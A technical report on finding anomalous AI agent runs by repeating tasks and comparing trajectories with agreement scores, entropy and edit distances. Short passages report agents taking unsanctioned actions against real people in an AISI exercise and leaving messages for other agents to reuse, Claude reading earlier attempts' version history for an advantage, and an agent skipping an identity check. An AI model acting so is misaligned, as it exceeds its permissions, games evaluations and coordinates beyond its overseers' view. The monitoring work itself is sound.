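# Finding unusual agent runs by repeating a task and clustering the trajectories

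## Running the same agent on the same task many times

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, calling tools and using their results to decide what to do next. An agent that gets the same task twice rarely acts in exactly the same way. Someone who runs an agent ten times on one task can compare the ten records, group the similar ones and pick out any that do not fit, without knowing which attempts succeeded. Agents tend to fail more often on tasks where their attempts disagree, but an agent that makes the same mistake every time will look consistent. The basic ideas come from research on question answering, where the model only had to produce a sentence or a number, and they are harder to apply when the model uses tools.

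### A three-tool agent

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, built a very simple agent with three tools. Search takes a query and returns document titles, Retrieve takes a title and returns the full text, and Finish submits an answer and ends the attempt. Suppose this agent has to name the birthplace of a newspaper's founder. On one attempt, it might search for the newspaper, retrieve the article, find the founder's name there, search for that name, retrieve the biography and finish with "Leeds". On another, it might guess the founder's name straight away, retrieve the biography of a namesake and finish with "York".

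Each attempt from a fresh start is a run, and *k* is the number of runs of the same task. A run's siblings are the other runs of the same agent on the same task. A run's trajectory is its full record, including the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results, and the final answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) writes a trajectory as τ = (s₀, a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), a starting state followed by alternating actions and observations over T steps. A label is a judgement from outside the runs that a run was right or wrong. It could come from a reference answer in the newspaper example, a test suite in a programming task, or a human reader in other cases. Terms vary between groups. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls a run a "trial", its record a "transcript", "trace" or "trajectory", and the logic that scores it a "grader".

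Runs differ because a language model samples each next piece of text from a probability distribution, and each step of an agent depends on everything before it. A slightly different first query brings back different documents, and the run may never return to the same path as the others. Mehta ran agents built on four different models ten times on each of 200 questions from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph. Ten runs contained an average of 2.3 to 4.2 distinct sequences of actions, depending on the model. Two runs can also reach the same answer through different sequences, so final answers alone understate how much an agent varies.

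### From majority votes to entropy

The method descends directly from self-consistency, a technique for getting better answers from a model that reasons in writing. Previously, the model usually wrote a single chain of reasoning, taking the most probable continuation at every point. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, instead sampled many chains for the same question, ignored the reasoning and took the most common final answer. One example asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, with the first stop after 20 miles and the second stop 15 miles before the end. The single most probable chain subtracts 20 from 60 and answers 40 miles. Two sampled chains reach the correct answer of 25 miles by different arithmetic.

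Choosing the most common answer relies on the hypothesis that correct chains of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach the same answer, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. With 40 sampled chains per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to its chain gave 74.1%, so the unweighted count did no worse. Wang and colleagues called the procedure a "self-ensemble" because all the votes come from one model. It requires no human annotation and no second model to train.

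A side result of theirs matters more here. The share of chains that agreed with the majority answer correlated strongly with accuracy, and they suggested reading a low share as a sign of low confidence. Mehta carries this over to agents as the agreement score,

s(x) = maxₐ (1/k) Σᵢ 1[fᵢ(x) = a],

where x is the task, fᵢ(x) is the final answer of run i, and the bracket counts 1 when that answer equals a and 0 otherwise. If seven of ten runs answer "Leeds", the score is 0.7. The vote itself travels less well than the score. In Mehta's experiments, taking the majority of three agent runs added between 0.1 and 2.0 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model, which is a reason to use repeated runs for flagging trouble and not mainly for electing an answer.

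Counting votes requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. This is usually easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but "Leeds", "Leeds, England" and "He came from Leeds" are three different strings. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) sample several answers, cluster the ones that mean the same thing, and measure how widely the answers spread over the clusters. A smaller language model trained to recognise entailment puts two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question. When Kuhn and colleagues checked this model's decisions by hand on 300 answers, it was right 92.7% of the time on one question set and 95.5% on the other.

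The measure of spread is entropy, and entropy taken over clusters of meaning goes by the name of semantic entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where the sum runs over the clusters c and p(c) is the probability that an answer falls in cluster c. Kuhn and colleagues obtained p(c) by adding up the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in each cluster. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a "discrete" version in which p(c) is just the fraction of sampled answers in the cluster. They needed it because GPT-4 did not expose its probabilities at the time, and found that it performed about as well. (Mehta describes semantic entropy as requiring access to token probabilities. That is true of the standard version but not of the discrete one, which works from the text alone.)

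Take ten runs of the newspaper task, of which seven answer Leeds, two York and one Leicester. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is

0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332 ≈ 1.16 bits.

Entropy is zero when all the runs fall in one cluster, and for ten runs it cannot exceed log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, which it reaches when no two runs agree. It also reacts to something that the agreement score ignores, namely how the minority divides:

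| Split of ten runs | Agreement score | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 7, 3 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 1.16 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 1.36 |
| ten different answers | 0.1 | 3.32 |

The value of an entropy threshold depends on the base of the logarithm, so anyone who borrows one from a publication needs to check which base it uses. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers Paris with probability 0.5, Rome with 0.4 and London with 0.1. They give the entropy as 0.94, using natural logarithms; in bits it is 1.36. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of Rome, the first two answers merge into one cluster with probability 0.9, and the entropy drops to 0.33, or 0.47 bits.

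The result also depends on how finely the clustering separates answers. In one case that Farquhar and colleagues report, a model sometimes gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and sometimes as 1998. The clustering put these in separate groups, so the model looked uncertain even though its answers were largely consistent.

Entropy over final answers can be used for agents without changes, but entropy over whole trajectories has to be adapted because entailment between sentences has no obvious counterpart for actions. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries may return the same result, while two identical calls to a service may return different results if the environment has changed. Someone therefore has to decide which differences matter for each task.

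### Odd runs, unstable tasks and unusual groups

An analyst with many trajectories may want to know which run is unusual among runs of the same task, which task is unstable, or which group of runs behaves differently from another. These questions need different comparisons, each resting on its own assumption, though people often treat them as one question.

Comparing runs of the same task can identify outliers, runs whose trajectories lie far from the others, for someone to read. This assumes that the agent behaves sensibly in most runs. If it reads the namesake's biography in nine runs out of ten, the outlier is the run that got the question right. The method also assumes that the runs are independent attempts at the same task. Mehta's design ensures this by giving every run a separate call and a new random seed, and by using tools that make no lasting changes. If the runs shared a database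 that they could modify, later runs would face a different task.

An unstable task is one on which the agent's runs differ widely. To find such tasks, the analyst gives each task a single score, such as agreement or entropy, and compares the scores. This assumes that varied runs indicate uncertainty, because an agent that knows how to do a task will tend to do it the same way, or at least reach the same result. The assumption is reasonable for final answers to factual questions. It is less reliable for trajectories, because a task with several good solutions can produce varied runs that all succeed. Variation across trajectories also mixes the model's uncertainty with randomness in the environment, as Lin and colleagues note. For example, a search engine whose results change from hour to hour can make a task look unstable for reasons unrelated to the agent.

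Comparing groups requires a reference group, a second set of runs from another model, version or condition. On Mehta's questions, agents built on Llama 3.1 70B averaged 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs, and those built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3. This difference can exist even if no single Llama run looks unusual among the other Llama runs. Similarly, if a software update makes an agent skip a verification step in every run, comparing those runs with each other won't reveal the change, but comparing them with runs from before the update will. Group comparison assumes that both groups had the same tasks, tools and sampling settings, so that they differ only in what is being studied.

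The most harmful mistake in practice is confusing a run with its task. You can't tell from a score computed for a whole task which of its runs is the bad one. The split of 7, 2 and 1 has an entropy of 1.16 bits whether the correct answer is Leeds, York, Leicester or none of them. Assigning that number to each run gives all ten the same score, so it can't be used to rank them.

*Generating with Confidence* (2023) distinguishes uncertainty, U(x), which depends only on the input x, from confidence, C(x, y), which also depends on a particular response y. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the variance σ² measures uncertainty and is the same for every value drawn, while −|y − μ|/σ measures confidence in a particular value y and falls as y moves away from the mean. Researchers have often used uncertainty to predict whether a specific response is correct, but the paper's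 experiments found confidence more reliable for that purpose. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that much of the field does not separate the two terms, and for simplicity the survey also treats them as mostly interchangeable.

The simplest run-level score for repeated agent runs is the share of all runs that gave the same answer as the run being scored. It is 0.7 for each Leeds run, 0.2 for each York run and 0.1 for the Leicester run. This score ranks the runs by how typical their answers are, but a typical answer may still be wrong.

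### Scoring the score, and the missing labels

Studies in this area usually report how well a score identifies failures as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. What an AUROC shows depends on what counts as a failure. In Mehta's figures, a failure is a task whose majority answer is wrong, so a high value is evidence that the score finds bad tasks but doesn't show whether it can find bad runs.

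Calculating an AUROC requires labels, even when calculating the score does not. Researchers get labels from benchmarks with known answers, but they are scarce elsewhere. *Measuring Agents in Production (2025)*, which draws on interviews with teams that run agents in real use, gives several reasons. Regulated fields lack public data, and some teams spent months collecting and labelling their own examples. Agents customised for individual clients have no common benchmark. Coding agents are a rare exception because a compiler and a test suite can check their work within minutes or less. The teams behind insurance agents learn of an error only through its consequences, such as a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient. Human evaluation remains the main check, at 74%.

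Labels for single steps are even scarcer, partly because judging a step may require seeing the rest of the trajectory. A grader can also be wrong. Anthropic mentions an agent that failed an evaluation as written even though it had found a better solution for the user.

Comparing a model's answers with one another requires no training set, so new questions can't differ from the ones a detector was trained on. A detector trained once on labeled answers can do worse when the questions change. Farquhar and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's internal states to predict whether its answer was correct. The classifier averaged an AUROC of 0.687 and did worse on questions from a different source than its training questions.

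## Collecting the runs

Comparing runs requires no labels, but it does require runs that differ because the agent was unsure about the task. If one run had more memory than another, or a newer version of the model, part of the difference between their trajectories comes from that instead. So anyone who collects runs needs to know what can make them differ and which of those causes they can hold fixed.

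An agent consists of a model and the program around it, called a scaffold, which writes the prompts, passes on the tool calls and ends the run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model Devstral-2 on the same 500 programming tasks in two scaffolds. The model solved 63.5% of the tasks in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other. If the scaffold changes halfway through a collection, its effect could hide all the other differences between runs.

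### What makes runs differ

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software that runs the model draws each token (a word or a piece of one) at random. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At 1.0 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower values favour the most likely tokens more strongly. At 0 it always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Another setting, top-p, restricts the draw to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p, so a top-p of 0.95 excludes the least likely tokens, which together hold roughly 5% of the probability.

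Even greedy decoding doesn't make every run identical. Computers round when they add decimal numbers, so the result depends on the order of the additions. A server usually processes several requests together in a batch, and the order of the additions depends on the batch. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, the last digits of the model's scores can therefore depend on which other requests share the server. If two tokens are nearly tied, that small difference can change which one is selected. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial model services are not deterministic even at temperature 0. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), it attributes this mainly to unpredictable changes in server load, which change the batch size. An analyst who calls a model over the internet can't control this variation.

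Running the model on one's own machines helps only partly. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The outputs still differed, and the differences were larger for models that reason at length before answering. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers reduced the differences a lot. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also lists driver versions and library updates as causes, and notes that specially written software can make outputs identical to the last bit, though with some drawbacks.

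The remaining variation comes from the tools and the environment. Search results change, services time out, and containers (the isolated environments in which agents run programs) run out of memory. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical command-line tasks, under six resource allowances. With unlimited resources, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher than under the strictest limits, and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. On SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, five times the memory raised the success rate by only 1.54 points, probably because those tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day but had not formally measured the effect.

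These errors matter even more when looking for odd runs than when computing an average. When the system kills a container, the trajectory stops abruptly, and almost any distance measure will flag the run as unusual even though the agent did nothing unusual. Resource limits can also turn a harmless difference in approach into a difference in outcome. On one statistical task, some models start by installing a large set of data science packages and run out of memory before writing any code, while others write the mathematics themselves using what is already installed. With more memory, both approaches can work.

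### Sixty thousand coding runs

Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest measurement of run-to-run variation in this report. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent tries to fix a reported problem in real software and automated tests check the result. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, 0 and the model's usual setting. They ran each of the 12 combinations on the full benchmark ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories. The figures below are the average percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation over the ten passes.

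| Model and scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Within a single combination, the best and worst passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A 3-point improvement measured from one run of the benchmark might be due to chance alone.

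Results vary much more between runs on individual tasks than in the average over 500 tasks. For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, at least one of five attempts succeeded on 52.9% of tasks, and all five succeeded on 15.5%. The difference means that on about 37% of tasks, five runs would include both successes and failures for an analyst to compare. The same calculation gives 27% for Devstral-2 on nano-agent, the strongest combination.

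Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread in any of the six pairs. Some of the standard deviations went up, but ten passes give too rough an estimate to conclude that greedy decoding increases variation. The table does rule out the idea that temperature 0 makes this kind of agent repeatable. Temperature 0 also changed the agent being studied, since DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. Someone who wants to know how an agent behaves in use should collect runs at the temperature its users get.

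Bjarnason and colleagues also looked for the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median position after the shared prompt was token 5 at the usual temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B in the same scaffold, the medians were token 9 and token 32. Runs at temperature 0 split later, but still within the first few percent of the trajectory.

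A small difference at that point can grow. In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to make a component of Django, a web framework, easier to loop over. The first 93 tokens of the runs were identical. Then the model planned to search for the relevant class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it assumed a file path, searched only that file, inserted its change in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed the tests. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify such early differences. They tested only coding agents, in scaffolds that keep the full history of the run without summarising it.

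### Checking that sampling works

Runs can also vary too little. When Mehta first ran Gemini 3 Pro at temperature 0.7, more than 99% of runs produced identical sequences of actions, because the service hosting the model did not fully apply the temperature unless the request also set top-p below 1.0. With top-p at 0.95, ten runs of a task produced an average of 3.2 distinct sequences. This fix is easy to miss because lowering top-p normally makes outputs less varied.

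An analyst who missed this would have concluded that Gemini was by far the most consistent of the four models. A quick precaution is to run a few open-ended tasks first and compare the full text of the runs. Yagubyan (2026) found in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* that fewer than 5% of final responses matched exactly at temperature 1.0, even when runs used the same tools in the same order. If several runs at a temperature well above 0 match word for word, the settings are a more likely explanation than an unusually consistent agent.

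Mehta also varied the temperature for all four models, using 20 questions and five runs of each:

| Model | Distinct sequences at 0.0 | At 0.3 | At 0.7 | Accuracy at 0.0, 0.3, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 82%, 83%, 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 85%, 87%, 85% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 85%, 87%, 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 75%, 76%, 75% |

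At temperature 0, two of the models took the same actions every time, while Llama still averaged 2.3 different sequences in five runs. This is compatible with the coding results because these tasks take only a few steps with three tools, so small differences in wording are unlikely to become different actions. Accuracy barely changed with temperature, but 20 questions are too few to detect a small change. However, GPT-4o, which Mehta tested separately, gained 9 points at temperature 0.

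The counts in this table are lower than the 2.3 to 4.2 sequences in Mehta's main experiment partly because they come from five runs instead of ten. Adding runs can raise the number of distinct sequences but can't lower it, so counts from different numbers of runs are not comparable.

### Isolating the model's share

Replacing tools with simulations is the cleanest way to remove the variation they introduce. Yagubyan built ten simulated tools, including a calendar, an email account and a contacts list, that always return the same output for the same input. Six models each attempted 19 tasks ten times. Ten runs of a task still produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 distinct sequences of tool names, depending on the model. Because the tools were fixed, that variation must come from the model and the machines that serve it.

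Real tools are harder to freeze. An analyst can record each call with its result and return the stored result when another run makes the same call, but eventually a run will make a call that no earlier run made. Stored results are also unreliable if a tool changes something, because the right answer to a query then depends on what the run has already done. Running the same tasks with frozen tools and then with live ones gives a rough idea of how much variation the environment adds. If the agent is already in use, its operators may need to know about that variation.

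Every run needs a fresh copy of the environment, and the copies should be identical down to small details. Microsoft (2026), in advice on testing extensions for agents, warns that user names, workspace paths and directory names can skew an agent's behaviour. A folder named after the experiment's purpose could do the same. For containers, Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit at which the system stops the run. With the limit at three times the benchmark's specification, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, and the change in scores was within the noise.

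A provider may replace the model behind a general product name, so the analyst should request a specific dated version where the provider offers one, and record it with every run. The record should also include the temperature, top-p, prompt, scaffold version, time and any limit on steps. It may not be obvious from a trajectory that the run ended because it hit a limit. Limits can also differ between scaffolds. Bjarnason and colleagues, for example, allowed 500 tool calls per run in one scaffold and 100 in the other.

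Some conditions, such as server traffic, will drift no matter what the analyst does. If one agent runs only in the morning and another only in the evening, the difference in traffic gets mixed up with the differences between the agents. Alternating between the agents spreads the drift over both. Anthropic suggests repeating coding evaluations at several times and on several days to average out this noise.

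### How many runs are enough

The answer depends on what the runs are for. To catch a rare behaviour, there have to be enough runs for it to occur at all. If it occurs with probability p in each run, independently of the others, the probability of seeing it at least once in k runs is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Rate of the behaviour | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs | 59 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 45% |
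| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 95% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Microsoft recommends at least five runs of each scenario. That is reasonable for checking whether a typical result was a fluke, but five runs would miss a behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs more than three times out of four. A 95% chance of seeing that behaviour at least once takes 59 runs. A single example might look like a glitch, so a second is useful, and a 95% chance of seeing at least two takes 93 runs. Each extra run also adds a trajectory that someone may have to read.

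The same formula gives an upper limit on how often a problem occurs when it appears in none of the runs. After ten clean runs, the problem could still occur in up to 26% of runs, at 95% confidence. The limit falls to 14% after 20 clean runs and to 5% after 59.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the capabilities of advanced models, ran a cyber-security exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs (8.2%). Nine of these came from one model's 43 runs (21%), and the tenth came from another model's 35 runs (3%). At those rates, ten independent runs would have had a 90% chance of showing the behaviour at least once with the first model and a 25% chance with the second. The rates are specific to this exercise, in which the agents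 had open internet access and some runs had a misconfigured prompt.

Detecting a small difference between two agents' average scores requires a different calculation. Bjarnason and colleagues use

n ≥ 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ)²,

where n is the number of passes over the benchmark for each agent, σ is the standard deviation between passes and Δ is the difference to detect. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. With σ at 1.5 points, the median in their experiments, a 2-point difference takes 9 passes for each agent and a 1-point difference takes 36. On 500 tasks, 36 passes are 18,000 runs per agent.

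### How precise is an agreement score?

The agreement score on a single task is an estimate as well. Suppose the agent's most likely answer has probability s*, which is the score that an unlimited number of runs would give. Mehta uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, to argue that with probability at least 1 − δ the observed score lies within

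√(ln(2/δ) / 2k)

of s*. At 95% confidence, that is ±0.78 for three runs, ±0.43 for ten and ±0.30 for twenty. Since the score can't exceed 1, a margin of 0.78 is almost useless, and Mehta calls the bound at k = 3 vacuous.

The derivation has a gap, too. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the share of one answer chosen in advance, but the agreement score uses whichever answer turned out to be the most common. Choosing the winner afterwards pushes the score upwards. Take an agent that answers "Leeds" half the time and "York" half the time, so that s* is 0.5. Three runs all say Leeds with probability 1/8 and all say York with probability 1/8, so they agree completely a quarter of the time. Otherwise they split two to one and the score is 2/3. The average score is

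1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.75.

With three runs per task, an agent that is effectively tossing a coin gets an average agreement score of 0.75 and would look perfectly consistent on about 25 of 100 tasks.

When all the runs agree, a different calculation is more useful than Hoeffding's, and it accounts for the winning answer being picked after seeing the runs. If the most likely answer has probability s*, the chance that k runs all give the same answer, whichever it is, is at most s* raised to the power k − 1. Setting this bound to 5% gives the lowest value of s* that is still plausible after k unanimous runs.

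| Runs | Hoeffding margin | Average score when s* = 0.5 (two answers) | Chance that all agree by luck (same case) | Lowest plausible s* if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±0.78 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.22 |
| 10 | ±0.43 | 0.62 | 0.2% | 0.72 |
| 20 | ±0.30 | 0.59 | 0.0002% | 0.85 |

Because the bias shrinks as k grows, a threshold chosen for three runs doesn't carry over to ten. One way to avoid the bias is to pick the most common answer from some of the runs and measure its share among the others. Another is to calculate what fraction of all pairs of runs agree. This estimates a slightly different quantity, the probability that two new runs would agree, but its average doesn't depend on the number of runs. In the coin-tossing example, that average is 0.5 for any k.

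Small samples can still be useful across a large set of tasks. Mehta found that most of the models were more accurate on tasks where three runs agreed, even though three runs reveal very little about any one task. Scores for whole trajectories are also noisy. Yagubyan split each task's ten runs in half and measured how similar the order of tool calls was within each half. The two measurements had a correlation of 0.66, which Yagubyan describes as moderate stability.

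### When runs influence one another

All of these calculations assume independent runs. Leftover files are the most common way to break that assumption. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes internal tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. Cached data can have a similar effect, and runs that compete for the same memory or processor can fail together. An agent whose memory persists between sessions needs a reset before every run, or the tenth attempt may follow the solution found in the first. Mehta couldn't rule out that providers cached the repeated prompts, but argued that such caching changes only response speed, not the distribution of outputs.

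Agents can also pass information to one another. In AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing accounts and files it had set up. Later agents found and used them. The ten runs with unsanctioned actions are therefore not independent, and the probabilities calculated above from AISI's rates are only illustrations. Separate containers would not have prevented this, because the agents communicated through a public website.

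Dependence reduces how much each additional run can tell the analyst. If the outcomes of any two runs have correlation ρ, then k runs estimate a rate about as precisely as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, twenty runs are worth about four. Copying can make this especially misleading, since runs that borrow from one another tend to agree, and the agreement score then rises without the agent being any more certain of the answer. To look for such influence, the analyst can check whether later runs are shorter or more alike than earlier ones, and search their trajectories for files, accounts or messages that the task did not supply.

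## Measuring how far apart two runs are

Mehta's count of distinct action sequences treats two runs that differ by one call the same as two runs with nothing in common. Finding unusual runs requires a finer measure that gives a distance for each pair of runs. The analyst also has to choose what to compare, because two runs can match on one layer of the trajectory and differ on another. The layers are the order of tool names, the arguments of each call, the final text, and the final state of the environment.

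Take an invented customer-service agent with four tools. L looks up an order, P checks the refund policy, R issues a refund and M sends the customer a message. Eight runs of the same refund request go as follows:

| Runs | Sequence | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | LPRM | looked up the order, checked the policy, refunded, sent a message |
| 6 | LPPRM | checked the policy twice |
| 7 | LRM | refunded without checking the policy |
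| 8 | LPRRM | refunded twice |

Most people who read these would worry about run 8 first, then run 7, and ignore run 6.

### Tool names

The edit distance (or Levenshtein distance) between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Runs 6, 7 and 8 are each one edit away from run 1. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence scales the distance to between 0 and 1, so their distances from run 1 become 0.20, 0.25 and 0.20. Run 7's distance is slightly higher only because run 7 is shorter. Runs 6 and 8 are 0.20 apart because they differ by one substitution, and run 7 is 0.40 from each of them.

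Tool-sequence similarity, as Yagubyan defines it, averages this over all pairs of runs and turns the distance into a similarity:

TSS = 1 − (2 / k(k − 1)) Σ_{i<j} d(sᵢ, sⱼ) / max(|sᵢ|, |sⱼ|),

where sᵢ is the sequence of tool names in run i, |sᵢ| is its length and d is the edit distance. Eight runs form 28 pairs. The ten pairs among runs 1 to 5 have distance 0. The fifteen pairs that join one of those runs to run 6, 7 or 8 add up to 5 × 0.65 = 3.25, and the last three pairs add 1.00. The average distance is 4.25/28 = 0.15, so the similarity is 0.85.

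These distances make a harmless second policy check and a double refund look equally odd. One remedy is to give more weight to calls with serious consequences. Suppose a refund weighs 3 and every other call weighs 1, and the analyst divides the weight of the added or missing calls by the total weight of the heavier run. Run 1 has a total weight of 6. Its distance is then 1/7 (0.14) from run 6, which has an extra policy check, 1/6 (0.17) from run 7, which is missing one, and 3/9 (0.33) from run 8, which has an extra refund. The double refund now ranks first, as it would with any refund weight above about 1.3.

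Weights help only with problems the analyst has thought of, and one weight can cancel the effect of another. If policy checks also get a weight of 3, run 7 moves up to 0.38, but runs 6 and 8 are tied again at 0.27.

Substitutions can also be weighted by how different the two steps are. *Skill Transfer* (2026), which compares a strong and a weak agent on the same task, gives every step a category at two levels. Replacing one step with another adds 0 to the distance if both levels match, 0.5 if only the first matches, 0.75 if only the second matches and 1 if neither does. With weights like these, switching to a different search tool could add less than replacing a search with a payment.

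Dividing by length makes small differences between long runs hard to detect. One extra refund in a run of 40 calls gives an unweighted distance of 0.02, which ordinary differences in exploration will easily hide. Dividing by length can also violate the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points never exceeds the distance through a third. Some clustering methods rely on this rule. For example, the sequences PR and RP are each 0.33 from PRP but 1.00 from each other.

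Tool names also give little information about an agent that does most of its work through one general tool. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, reports runs of OpenAI's coding agent Codex on data-transformation tasks. Almost all of the agent's actions had the same name, a generic instruction to execute a command. Labelling each command by what it does (searching, editing, testing) recovers some of the detail. In another of the paper's examples, two runs called the same function with the same main argument, but only one filled in an optional setting. The two runs looked identical because the record kept only function names.

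### Arguments

Yagubyan's argument consistency treats the arguments of a call as a set of name–value pairs, such as {order: 4417, amount: 40}. At each step that two runs both reach, it divides the number of pairs they share by the number of distinct pairs in either:

AC = (1/|S|) Σ |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

where A and B are the two runs' argument sets at that step, and the sum covers S, every combination of two runs and a step that both reach. If one run refunds $40 on order 4417 and another refunds $400 on the same order, the calls share one pair out of three, and the step scores 1/3. Tool-sequence similarity would be a perfect 1.

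The weakness of this measure is that it matches calls by position, so one inserted call misaligns everything after it. The second policy check in run 6 is compared with the refund in run 1, and the refund in run 6 with the message in run 1. Suppose L and P take only the order number, R takes the order number and the amount, and M takes a customer number and a text. The first four steps then score 1, 1, 1/2 and 0, an average of 0.63, even if the two runs gave identical arguments to every call they had in common. Yagubyan's statement that different tools at the same step score 0 therefore holds only if the tools share no argument. Calls beyond the end of the shorter run don't count, so a run that issued a second refund after its message, LPRMR, could score 1 against run 1.

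Aligning the calls first and comparing their arguments afterwards is safer. *AgentLTL* (2026) combines the two steps in one edit distance, in which an insertion, a deletion or a change of tool adds 1, and the same tool with different arguments adds 0.5. In its worked example, two traces differ in the arguments of one call, one trace has a call that the other lacks, and a third call matches exactly, so the distance is 1.5. *AgentLTL* uses this distance to compare an agent's trace with a correct reference trace, but the calculation works just as well between sibling runs. However, it gives all differences in arguments the same weight, so refunding $400 instead of $40 adds 0.5, and so does changing one word in the message to the customer.

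### Final text and resulting state

Checking whether final messages match exactly is nearly useless because models rarely word a reply the same way twice. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) uses two looser checks. One lowercases both texts and measures their word overlap. The other extracts the numbers from each text in order of appearance and counts those that agree to within 0.01.

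Word overlap and comparing numbers by position can both misjudge how far apart two runs are. "Your refund was approved" and "your refund was not approved" have opposite meanings but a word-overlap score of 0.89 out of 1. "We refunded $40, which will arrive in 5 days" and "within 5 days you will receive $40" give the same amount and timing but share no number in the same position.

Comparing texts by meaning avoids most of these problems. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) did this for an agent that decides on access requests. The final answers formed two large groups, one of 58 and one of 37, with three single answers left over. The user treated the single answers as negligible, but someone looking for odd runs would read them first.

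A final message may also be a poor account of what the agent did. Run 8 could tell the customer about one refund of $40 in the same words as run 1. The analyst has to look at the resulting state to find out how much money left the account. τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, measures success by comparing the database at the end of a run with a target database. Without a target, an analyst can still compare the final databases of sibling runs. Run 8's database would differ from the rest unless the refund system had rejected the duplicate.

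Runs 6 and 7 would leave the same database as run 1 because a policy check only reads information. That is the right result for run 6, but it hides a skipped safeguard in run 7. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an airline's agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. No harm results, but someone who guessed a reference could use the same shortcut. State comparison also misses anything outside the snapshot, so a copy of the database won't show an email that has already gone out.

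### What the agent did and in what order

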